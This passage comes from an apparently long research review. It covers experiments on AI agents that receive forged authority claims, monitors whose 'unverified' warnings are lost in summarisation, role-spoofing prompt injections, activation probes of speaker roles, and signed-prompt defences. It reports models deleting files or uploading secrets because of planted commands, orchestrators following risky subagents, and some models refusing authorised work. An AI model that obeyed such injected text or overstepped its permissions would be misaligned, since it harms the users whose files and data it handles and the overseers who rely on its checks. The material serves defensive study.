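The same named model can also behave differently between trials. Leong accessed the commercial models through an institution's gateway, and in one condition GPT-4.1 deleted files in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another. Leong released no data or code with the paper, and nobody has independently repeated the work.

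### What the system prompt forbids

In these trials, the system prompt told the assistant to consult its memory and didn't prohibit deletion. Leong also used a restrictive prompt, which gave the assistant read-only access and forbade deletion. Across fifteen models tested with that prompt and 50 new notices written by GPT-5.1, 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76 per cent) included a delete call. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of these calls, and twelve models made none.

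Both the prohibition and the new notices could have contributed to the improvement, and a smaller experiment varied them separately. With the original fixed notice, o4-mini deleted in 96 per cent of trials under the permissive prompt and 40.5 per cent under the restrictive one. With new notices, it never deleted anything under either prompt. Changing the notice therefore reduced o4-mini's deletions more than adding the prohibition did. Three of the five models in this experiment hardly ever deleted anything, so their results couldn't show an effect of either change.

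The results with the permissive prompt also make it unclear how much the forged notices' official appearance affected compliance. Leong gave ten models a casual note from a colleague who claimed no position or priority and asked them to delete a folder because it held only old scratch files. Each model complied in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them, including both Claude models, complied more often than they did with a forged official notice.

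It's hard to call this a failure, because nothing in the prompt or the memory told the assistant to keep the folder, and the colleague gave a sensible reason for deleting it. But the assistant had no more evidence of who wrote the casual note than of who wrote the forged one. Much of the compliance with forged notices may therefore come from a general readiness to act on whatever is in memory, rather than from the notices' false authority.

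False claims of authority appear to matter more when the assistant faces a rule that only someone in charge could lift. In another test, Leong gave three models a read-only prompt. In every trial the user asked for a deletion, and only the record in memory varied. A record claiming that the assistant's permissions had been temporarily raised led to a delete call in 53 of 150 trials. There were no delete calls when a record of the same length gave a practical reason for the deletion, when the record forbade it, or when there was no record. But GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 calls, so this is mainly a finding about one older model.

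A model's resistance can also depend on how the notice is worded. In one test, GPT-5.5 never obeyed notices full of priority markings and claims of special authority. When Leong rewrote the instruction as a calm maintenance request with no claim of authority, the model complied in 84 per cent of trials. Testing only the first kind of notice would have made it look immune to forgeries, yet in another experiment it obeyed a different forged notice in all 150 trials. A developer testing whether a model resists false claims of authority therefore also needs to know whether it resists the same request without those claims.

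### Why stated suspicion is a poor measure

The first version's most striking result came from a scoring error. It reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected fabricated authority in 148 of 150 trials and deleted the files in 149, which would mean that the model knew the notice was false and obeyed it anyway. But the program that counted detections only searched the model's replies for ten phrases. Leong had told the model to look for fabricated claims before acting, and the replies repeated those words while saying that it had found none.

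Leong then repeated the experiment and kept every reply in full. The program again scored all 150 trials as detections. Two models that read the replies without seeing those scores disagreed with almost all of them, and only one of the two found any reply that treated the notice as fabricated or untrustworthy. GPT-4.1-mini had examined the notice, judged it plausible and followed it.

A model's response also depends heavily on how the experimenter words the instruction. Under one version of the instruction to check for forgeries, GPT-4.1-mini voiced suspicion in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in only 6. A longer version, tested with the same notices, asked whether any claims looked authentic or fabricated, then told the model to go on with the user's request. Under that version, the model never voiced suspicion and deleted every time.

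Some models also voiced suspicion without reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a neutral maintenance note in all 150 trials when told to look for false claims of authority, and in 105 of 150 without that instruction. An assistant that flags every note will catch the forged ones, but its warnings won't help anyone tell them from genuine ones.

After models replaced the phrase search as the way to read replies, few replies were found to voice suspicion and still obey. Leong counted 509 trials across ten models in which a model deleted files after being told to check for forgeries, and the model had voiced suspicion in 25 of them. This count needs careful interpretation because "suspicion" included calling a claim unverifiable as well as calling it false, and no person checked the readings. What a model says about a source also doesn't establish whether anything inside the model keeps track of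 that source, which researchers can study only by measuring its activations.

### How "unverified" disappears

A record can become false without anyone forging it. Suppose a planning agent writes that a payment is authorised but adds that nobody has verified this. Another agent summarises the note, a third stores a shorter version, and a fourth model, the *monitor*, reads what is left and decides whether to let the payment through. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how often such warnings get lost and what happens when they do.

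Hu wrote 40 requests that would be fine with proper authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data dashboard. Each monitor received every request in four conditions: with no claim about authorisation, with a claim marked as unverified and attributed to the planning agent, with the bare claim that the action was authorised, and with the claim marked as verified. The table gives approval rates in per cent for six of the eleven monitors.

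| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

For the first four models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving. For the last two, which run on their makers' servers, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers to each request.

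Five of the eleven monitors clearly responded to the warning, and all five approved far more requests without it. The other six were already approving requests with claims marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B was the most extreme case, approving 4 per cent of requests with no claim and 99 per cent of those with a claim marked as unverified, so the warning did almost nothing to offset the claim.

The last two columns are nearly identical, so telling these monitors that an action was authorised worked about as well as telling them that somebody had verified the authorisation. "Verified" was also just a word in the note. Hu used it as a reference point, not as an example of real verification, but a monitor that accepts it has no protection against a planning agent that lies.

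The bare claim left out both the planning agent's name and the warning, so the table can't show which omission mattered. A further test on three monitors examined the two separately. Qwen2.5-14B approved 98 per cent of requests with the bare claim, 87 per cent when the note said only that the requester had reported the authorisation, and 16 per cent when it said "unverified". Telling this monitor who made the claim barely helped, although a careful reader would want to know the source. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero for all three monitors.

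The warning also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's approval of routine, harmless requests from 70 to 40 per cent. The monitor had become more reluctant in general, not necessarily better at telling good requests from bad ones.

### Summaries and memories

Hu then had ordinary models do the rewriting, with no attempt to deceive. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether the rewrites kept the warning's meaning, even if they dropped the exact word.

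Most summaries kept the warning that the authorisation was unverified. Of 60 summaries, between 10 and 13 per cent lost it completely, or 17 per cent counting those that only weakened it. Nearly all the complete losses came from the smallest summariser, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Memory notes lost the warning much more often. Across five models, the share of notes that stated the authorisation as plain fact ranged from 36 per cent for Mistral-7B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama lost the warning in none of its twelve summaries, so its poor result on notes came from compressing them for storage, not from a general inability to handle the word "unverified".

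When Hu put a summariser, a memory and a monitor in sequence, approval of risky requests rose from 0–5 per cent to 57–81 per cent, depending on the monitor. A better summariser kept some form of the warning in 98 per cent of notes, up from 59 per cent, but approval fell by only about ten percentage points. The better summaries often stated first that the action was authorised and put the warning in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly qualified the claim.

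One remedy is to tell the monitor to accept only verified authorisation and refuse anything merely asserted. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where losing the warning no longer made any difference. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction made the difference larger, and Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many harmless requests even when the note called them verified. A firm would have to test the instruction on its own monitor before relying on it.

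Putting the status in a labelled data field didn't reliably preserve it either. After one summary, the field survived in more than 80 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs but only 10 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's, even though Llama had preserved the same warning every time it appeared in ordinary prose. A model that rewrites the whole note can drop the status, whatever its format. Hu recommends that software carry the status separately from the text, but didn't build or test such a system.

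Most of these models are small. The nine monitors that Hu ran locally have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, inexpensive model. Today's leading models may well keep the warning more often, so the percentages are a poor guide to how they behave. But firms have a reason to use cheap models for summarising and note-taking, and a strong monitor can't recover a warning that an earlier model deleted.

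### Trusting a familiar brand

When agents work in teams, one model, the *orchestrator*, divides a task among *subagents* and decides whose advice to act on. It often sees a label naming each subagent's model, which is another claim about identity that it can't check. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels matter in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. They built 1,890 tasks with four subagents each, gave one of the four a risky private goal, and changed the labels that the orchestrator saw. Their tests covered eight orchestrators and three host programs, with 27,826 valid runs.

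The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 per cent of tasks when labels truthfully showed which subagents came from its own model family, and in 74.6 per cent when the researchers reversed those labels. In the examples they print, the models behind the labels also changed, so the label alone may not explain the whole increase. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on what the team did. The risky response determined the team's action in 18.1 per cent of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed ones.

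In runs where another subagent contradicted the risky advice, orchestrators still adopted that advice or let the risky subagent carry out the work 72.0 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of orchestrator and host program. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged these outcomes, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 96 runs was good but not perfect.

Mao and colleagues also tried two opposite remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores, although harm at the end of a run rose slightly under two of the three host programs. Keeping the labels and proving they were genuine raised that harm under all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 (higher is worse) under the worst affected.

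A subagent can be the model its label names and still have a harmful goal that somebody else gave it, so authenticating the label doesn't show that the subagent's advice is sound. Only one orchestrator was tested, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Changing only the source

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, came closest to isolating the effect of a source. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent has to choose a tool and fill in its details, such as the recipient of an email. They added one sentence to each task, marked in one version as coming from a trusted, current source and in the other as coming from an untrusted, outside one. The two versions were otherwise identical.

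Changing the marker changed the action in 5.4 per cent of cases when the sentence pointed to a wrong answer, and in 1.7 per cent when it supported the right one. The other evidence in each task already determined the right action, so an agent that relied on that evidence would choose the same action regardless of the marker. The low rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the models ignored the marker.

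Averaged over five models, agents made errors in 6.7 per cent of cases without the added sentence, 9.5 per cent when a misleading sentence carried the untrusted marker, and 12.2 per cent when it carried the trusted one. Marking the sentence as untrusted rather than trusted therefore removed about half of the extra errors. An agent that ignored untrusted text when deciding would have stayed at 6.7 per cent.

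Liao and colleagues had also given the models a rule stating which sources they could rely on. Without that rule, errors rose from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent when the misleading sentence came from an untrusted source. The rule helped Mistral-Small most, cutting its errors from 20.8 to 2.7 per cent, but didn't help DeepSeek-V2-Lite at all. It also reduced errors when the misleading sentence came from a trusted source, so part of the gain seems to come from more careful handling of conflicting evidence in general.

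Removing some of the good evidence can reveal an influence on a model's choice that was hidden before. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. The small model Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern of right, wrong and right again occurred in 2.4 per cent of such comparisons. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke conflicts, so the rate doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake in actual use.

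This experiment marked sources with words in the prompt. A real agent gets a trusted record through one tool and a stranger's email through another, with role tags around each, and it might respond more strongly or more weakly to those differences than to a written marker. People also disagree about which sources should count. When outside annotators labelled a sample of the evidence, their combined judgement matched the researchers' labels 78.9 per cent of the time.

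### Belief, words and actions

These experiments all involve unverifiable claims, but they record quite different things. Only some include a genuine case to compare with the false one.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Genuine case for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Abbas and Xu | The model's verdict on who the user is | None |
| Leong | Voiced suspicion, and calls to a delete tool | Authorised deletions, in some tests |
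| Hu | Approval of an action proposed by another agent | The same claim marked "verified" |
| Mao and colleagues | Which subagent gets the work and whose advice prevails | Runs with truthful labels |
| Liao and colleagues | The tool chosen and the details filled in | The same sentence marked as trusted |

These measures can't substitute for one another. Qwen accepted a user's false claim to be a developer but said that this gave the user no new access. The orchestrator Kimi-K2.6 had one of the lowest harm scores under its host program, yet Mao and colleagues found that it went along with the risky subagent every time another subagent contradicted it. The score measured how the runs ended rather than how the model decided whom to trust. Actions matter most for a firm's files and money, but a record of actions alone can miss a weakness that happens to do no damage in the test.

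An experiment on whether a model checks who is asking has to include genuine instructions as well as false ones, because a model that refuses everyone will also reject every forgery. It has to compare how often the model follows each kind while keeping the request the same. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B appeared to distinguish between real and false claims when the false claim carried a warning: approval was 60.9 per cent for claims marked verified and 5.2 per cent for those marked unverified. Without the warning, the gap was less than one percentage point.

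In Leong's test of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never deleted files in response to a forged notice. With the messages arranged in the same way, it also carried out none of 50 deletions that the system had properly authorised, so the first result does not show that it could tell forged authorisation from genuine. When the conversation ended with a message from the user instead of a tool result, it carried out 26 of the 50 authorised deletions.

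## Measurements inside models: how they represent who is speaking

In one test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview refused forged and authorised deletions alike. A model that does this may still distinguish between the two internally. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such a distinction in the numbers the model computes as it reads. Several groups did this in 2026, and they disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

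### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the next layer works on. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these lists to predict something about the token, such as which role tag encloses it. For each role *r*, the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *h*, then turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

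score(*r*) = *w*(*r*) · *h* + *b*(*r*)

P(*r*) = exp(score(*r*)) / (sum of exp(score) over all roles)

Training the probe changes only its weights *w* and constants *b*, not the model. If the probe predicts well on new text, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, though the model may not use it.

A probe can also learn the wrong feature. Users mostly write questions and requests, so a probe trained on real conversations could identify user messages by detecting questions, without learning anything about tags.

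Ye and colleagues designed their training data to prevent this. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped identical copies of each in the tags for different roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, assistant and tool. An advertisement for a barbecue class might appear once as a user's message and once as a tool's output. The word "BBQ" has different activations in the two copies only because the tags differ. They left out the tags' own activations, so the probe had to learn how a tag affects the text inside it. They call the probability the probe gives to the user role *Userness*, and use similar names for the other roles.

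### Right tags, no tags and wrong tags

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to real dialogue, starting with a conversation in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on the probe for reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3 per cent and the assistant's replies scored 5 per cent.

They next removed every tag. A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have had nothing left to detect, but the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The passages that had been reasoning still scored 85 per cent for reasoning and 2 per cent for user.

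An agent that reads email faces this conflict when text that sounds like a user arrives as tool output. To test this case, Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations from two public collections and measured the users' messages in four models, first under user tags and then under tool tags. The figures are average probabilities in per cent.

| Model | User tags: read as user | Tool tags: read as user | Tool tags: read as tool |
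|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the models identified the speaker by tags alone, the middle column would be near zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models have no separate features for "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user". Tags and style both shift the activation in the same direction, and style shifts it more. The researchers call this *role confusion*.

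The tags do have some effect, since the tool reading rises from 5 per cent or less to between 9 and 20 per cent. The models could also represent the tag better elsewhere in their activations, in a form this probe doesn't detect.

Position, like style, can be a misleading cue. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens into the input scored about 5 per cent. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained to separate roles had partly learned to use position instead.

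The method works better for some roles than for others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that user and assistant text were clearly separable in every model they tried, while reasoning text was clearly separable less often. The results for user text therefore have broader support than those for reasoning.

### Predicting when an agent obeys

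To test whether role confusion is connected to what models do, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets to an outside site. They kept the command's wording the same but wrote 212 framings to put around it. Some included a plain statement that the text came from the user, others imitated the message format of a different model, and 30 gave no indication of role.

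The researchers ran 1,000 trials with randomly chosen framings and measured the Userness of the command alone, before the agent had generated anything. The agent uploaded the file in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest-Userness group and 70 per cent in the highest, with the rate rising almost steadily in between. The probe's reading was similarly related to the success of the paper's best-known attack, which passes off text as the model's own reasoning.

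Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each framing declared, because framings that claim to come from the user might be better attacks regardless of their effect on the probe. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 on the log-odds scale. A rise of ten percentage points in Userness therefore multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8.

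### Thermometer or lever

The probe may measure something that accompanies obedience but doesn't cause it. Mogford, a professional tester of AI systems' defences, compared it in a post on the forum LessWrong to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill, though cooling it cures nobody. Mogford rebuilt the experiments for gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction as the paper's, though not always of the same size.

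The obvious test is to change the activation without changing the text. Mogford took 16 harmful requests, each with two attack texts that made the same argument in different styles. One style succeeded 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Mogford first tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed how often the attacks worked.

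Steering the model along the probe's direction had not changed its behaviour, which suggested that the probe detects something that doesn't control behaviour. Mogford withdrew that conclusion after running a control. The control used the average difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks the model had refused, which should have changed the outcome if any direction could. Steering the weaker attacks towards success instead lowered their success rate from 25 to 19 per cent, a difference of one request out of 16. Steering the stronger attacks towards refusal lowered theirs from 75 to 62 per cent. If the method can't shift behaviour even along a direction built for that purpose, its failure along the probe's direction is only weak evidence that the probe's direction doesn't affect behaviour.

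Mogford then tried *patching*, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Putting the weaker text's activations into the stronger text's run cut success from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Patching changed behaviour only when the disturbance was so large that its content made no difference.

Mogford still thinks two other observations favour the thermometer. About 95 per cent of the difference in activations between the two styles lay outside the directions the probes use, and the probe no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. The first observation seems weak, because rewording a passage changes much that is unrelated to compliance, and the remaining 5 per cent could be the part that affects it. The second is a bigger problem for Ye and colleagues, but 16 requests leave little variation to predict once style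 is fixed.

### The reply

One of the paper's authors replied under the post, conceding that the probe's direction is a measurement taken downstream of the model's role feature, not a means of manipulating the feature itself, and that the team's steering results had looked promising but proved fragile. The paper's causal claim, however, relies on *instrumental variables* rather than steering. Economists use this method when they can't manipulate the suspected cause directly but can manipulate something that influences it.

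In the agent trials, the command stays fixed while its framing varies, and both Userness and obedience vary with the framing. Obedience can't have caused the Userness reading, which was taken earlier. A hidden third factor could explain the link only if it changed with real role tags, responded to false declarations of role, and influenced whether the model complies. The paper argues that anything meeting all three conditions is either the model's sense of role or part of it.

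This is a better argument than the correlation alone, and it establishes that framing changes behaviour. Its weak point is the assumption that a single hidden factor would have to meet all three conditions, when one framing could have two separate effects. Imitating the start of a new message might raise Userness and also make the web page appear to have ended, so that the model no longer treats the command as part of the text to summarise. Enclosing the command in a data record might lower Userness and also make the command look like something to store. Userness and obedience would then rise and fall together without one causing the other. Economists have to assume that the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause they are studying, and these trials can't test that assumption.

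The author could reasonably count looking like a new message as part of having a role, but that would make the claim much broader. "Role" would then cover nearly every cue that separates an instruction from material to work on, and the finding would be closer to "models obey text that looks to them like an instruction".

### Interventions that did move behaviour

Despite Mogford's failures, such interventions can have much more specific effects, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) showed with Qwen-2.5-7B in *Readable Before Actionable*. They defined a role direction as the average difference in activations between prompts where the user wanted a command carried out and prompts where the user wanted the same command summarised as data. Then, in 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, they copied only the component along that direction from one run into the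 other. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 per cent of pairs, while copying everything except that component switched it in 4 to 7 per cent.

The direction may not represent the source of a request. Both requests in each pair came from the user, as did all the prompts used to find the direction. A direction that separates "calculate this" from "summarise this" may well carry information about what the model will do next, so it would be unsurprising if changing it changed which tool the model chose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs don't isolate role.

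Their depth measurements are harder to explain away, because the distinction was already readable in layers where copying the component never changed the choice. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B, where a probe could detect an attack in the early layers but interventions had almost no effect on compliance before layer 19. A steering experiment can therefore fail because it was done at the wrong depth.

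Steering can also fail because the direction found by the most accurate probe is not the best one to steer along. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between system prompts and users in Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always sided with the user. A probe predicted which side would win with 97 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes), compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. On the four conflicts used for steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of coherent replies without steering. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to only 15.6 per cent, while steering along the average of four less accurate probes raised it to 53.0 per cent.

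So if steering along a probe direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature. Even when steering does change the model's behavior, the effect needs checking. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that steering vectors built from social cues such as authority made the model follow instructions more, regardless of whose instructions they were.

### Probes that lose the signal

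Leong trained probes on four open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to distinguish text marked as coming from the system, the user, a retrieved document or memory. The probes were 97.5 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, accuracy fell to chance.

In the tomato conversation, by contrast, removing the tags changed almost nothing, because real dialogue keeps its style without them and the probes of Ye and colleagues responded to that style. Leong's probes had evidently relied on the markers, and nothing in the remaining text helped them. Likewise, no probe could do better than chance on the copies of the barbecue advertisement without their tags, because the copies would be identical.

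Leong's second experiment tested whether the models represented an instruction's source as anything more abstract than its formatting. Leong wrote 2,160 prompts for each of two models, attributing instructions either to the user or to a retrieved document while matching or balancing their position, quotation and role markers. The probes still separated the two sources at 95 per cent or better within one grammatical form. But they also perfectly separated two phrases, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", that referred to the same source. They did no better than about chance when trained on first-person wording and tested on third-person wording, or the reverse.

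The probes could therefore have been detecting the attribution phrase. Leong had decided in advance to halt the test if the probe's accuracy in the model's earliest layer, before much processing had occurred, exceeded a set threshold. Accuracy exceeded it on both models, reaching 58 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, where guessing would give 50, and 83 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. Leong rightly treats the result as uninterpretable, because it neither supports an abstract representation of source nor rules one out.

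In 1,895 trials across seven models, steering along the source directions never changed whether the model's text mentioned the deletion tool. A refusal that named the tool counted as a mention, so a change from obeying to refusing could have gone unnoticed. On five of the seven models, the interventions meant to show that steering worked at all also failed. This null result has the same weakness as Mogford's.

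Neither set of probes found a representation of the text's source itself. Such a representation would stay the same when an impostor changed style or wording, and would change when the host changed the tag. The probe readings in Ye and colleagues' work depend too much on style to meet this test, and Leong's depend on markers and phrases. Even a model that tracked its tags perfectly would represent only the channel through which the text arrived.

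### Larger models

The largest model Ye and colleagues probed has 120 billion parameters, and they leave bigger ones to future work. Outsiders can't read the activations of the leading commercial models, so most of the newer evidence about those models is behavioural. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put malicious requests into tool output, disguised as new user messages by imitating both a user's style and the surrounding format. They also sent the same requests in real user messages, to show how much of any refusal was due to the request itself.

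GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 carried out requests about as often when they were planted as when the user made them. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8 per cent of the user's requests and 47.8 per cent of the planted ones, while the figures for Claude Opus 5 were 28.6 and 29.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out fewer requests when they were planted, with its rate falling from 34.8 to 22.0 per cent. The test let the attacker insert any characters without filtering, so a careful host would do better than this.

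The host's real markers are special tokens that nobody can type, so a model can reliably tell who is speaking by finding the latest one and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues note that a two-layer network could do this. However, ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn this method, because style and formatting indicate the same role as the special tokens in normal conversations. The researchers found that training a small artificial model against style-based attacks made it more vulnerable to format-based attacks. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against style-based attacks likewise left it vulnerable to format-based ones. Better resistance to one kind of imitation could therefore mean only that the model has switched from one unreliable cue to another.

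### Using the mismatch as an alarm

A host already has a record that an email came through a mail tool. It can compare that record with a probe's reading and raise an alarm when the probe classifies a passage of the email as the user speaking. Ye and colleagues suggested this kind of detector, and Edelman and colleagues built one. They trained their probes on conversations filled with random tokens, which have no style to learn from. They report near-perfect separation between clean inputs and ones with a spoofed role, with fewer false alarms on harmless data than earlier detectors. The training uses no examples of attacks, so the detector can't simply have memorised them.

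Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results from role probes on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 2,000 injection attempts and 1,000 harmless inputs for each model, and scored detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (guessing gives 0.5). The last column shows the best of the five detectors they compared.

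| Model | Role probe, all attacks | Role probe, successful attacks | Role probe, failed attacks | Best detector, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.836 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.935 |

The role probe did better on the attacks that worked, as the theory of role confusion predicts. But this wasn't quite a test of mismatch, because Gupta and Tembey put the outside text in the user's message under a heading and measured how much it resembled *system* text. Many of their attacks also didn't try to impersonate anyone, so a detector of impersonation should be expected to miss them.

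Developers can run such checks on their own largest models. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5. Gupta and Tembey describe a case from Anthropic's research in which a readout of Claude Opus 4.5's activations showed that the model had registered some search results as an injection, though its answer didn't mention this. Both examples concern whether an attack is present, which is different from who the model takes to be speaking, since an injection can fail because the model recognizes it.

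Whether the bookkeeper's firm could use a detector would probably depend mainly on how many false alarms it raised. Suppose that one email in 1,000 contains an attack, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless emails. Of 10,000 emails, it would flag about 9 or 10 attacks and 100 harmless messages. The harmless ones would probably include forwarded chats, which contain text that real users wrote. Ye and colleagues' table shows that such text reads strongly as the user even under tool tags. The firm could tolerate that many false alarms if the detector only made the assistant ask the bookkeeper to confirm before sending anything, but not if it blocked the flagged emails.

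The alarm may miss some attacks because they produce no mismatch. Examples include a stranger's email that the bookkeeper has pasted into the chat, and text that doesn't sound like the user and makes a false statement about a rival software package.

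## Cryptographic designs: signed prompts, protected histories and delegation tokens

Since 2024, researchers and security companies have proposed digitally signing almost everything an agent handles, including its prompts, history, permissions and payments. The reasoning behind these designs is much older than language models. A signature is either valid or invalid, so nobody has to choose a threshold for stopping the assistant, as they must with a detector that scores a model's activations. Repeatedly rewording an email also brings an attacker no closer to forging a signature.

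### Who speaks for whom

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) examines how a server should decide whether to grant a request that has passed through several machines. It starts from the fact that people never communicate with programs directly. Every request arrives on a channel, which in the paper can be a wire from a terminal or a key that signs messages. The server has to use the channel to work out whose request it is.

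Their theory uses two main expressions. "A says s" means that A made the statement or request s. "A ⇒ B", read as "A speaks for B", means that whenever A says something, the server may act as though B had said it too. Under the *handoff axiom*, anyone may appoint others to speak for them. If A says that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A.

Suppose the firm's server knows that the key K speaks for the assistant. It also holds a statement, signed with the bookkeeper's own key, that the assistant speaks for the bookkeeper. A request signed with K then arrives:

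1. K says "send the March invoices".
2. K ⇒ Assistant, so Assistant says "send the March invoices".
3. Bookkeeper says (Assistant ⇒ Bookkeeper), so Assistant ⇒ Bookkeeper.
4. Therefore, Bookkeeper says "send the March invoices".

The last line means only that the server may treat the request as coming from the bookkeeper, who may never have seen it. A complete handoff is therefore dangerous, because every request the assistant makes counts as the bookkeeper's, even if a stranger's email prompted it.

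For delegation, Lampson and colleagues use a more limited form. The bookkeeper authorises the assistant to act on the bookkeeper's behalf, and the assistant accepts. It then makes such requests by quoting the bookkeeper, so the derivation now ends with "(Assistant for Bookkeeper) says 'send the March invoices'". The firm can give "Assistant for Bookkeeper" fewer permissions than the bookkeeper has, for example by letting it read invoices but not send them.

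The theory doesn't guarantee that the quotation is accurate. Lampson and colleagues point out that whoever is quoting "could be mistaken or lying". Their example of a delegate was an accounting program, whose behaviour an administrator could check before installing it. A language model that reads strangers' mail may attribute a stranger's request to the bookkeeper, and the derivation will still be valid.

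### Secret marks on trusted text

The first proposals for language models relied on the model to check where instructions came from. In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) proposed that authorised users sign sensitive instructions so that a model could distinguish them from instructions in other text. According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), the signing tool is GPT-4 with a suitable prompt. It rewrites permitted instructions in a coded form and leaves the others unchanged. Suo either prompted or fine-tuned the application's model to recognise the coded instructions and turn them back into commands. Suo reports substantial resistance to several kinds of injection. However, the method works more like a password than a digital signature, because anyone who learned the coded form of an instruction could put it in an email.

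Other schemes protect the boundary around a passage instead of its wording. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes signing the boundaries with a private key, so that attackers can't forge a valid closing tag in the text they plant. *FATH* (2024) uses hash-based tags.

A simpler remedy is to make the boundary hard to guess. An earlier method picked separators at random from a list, but attackers could read the list in the published code. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) proposes generating a new separator for each request from a *nonce*, a value used only once. Knowing the method doesn't help an attacker who lacks the nonce. The paper doesn't claim that this is as strong as cryptographic authentication. For production use, it recommends *HMAC*, which mixes a secret key into a hash so that only someone with the key can compute it.

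*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) includes these ideas in a larger framework, with contributors from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and other companies. The host computes a hash for each prompt from details such as its origin, content and metadata, and puts the hash in the surrounding tags. Before the model reads a prompt, the host can reject it if the hash doesn't match. The example hash in the user's tags, 7c3d0c6d, has eight hexadecimal characters, which allow about 4.3 billion values, so a guess will almost never succeed. But if the hash were computed without a secret key, someone could put a fake user message in an email and compute the correct hash for it. Neelou and colleagues compare their scheme to HMAC, which does use a secret key.

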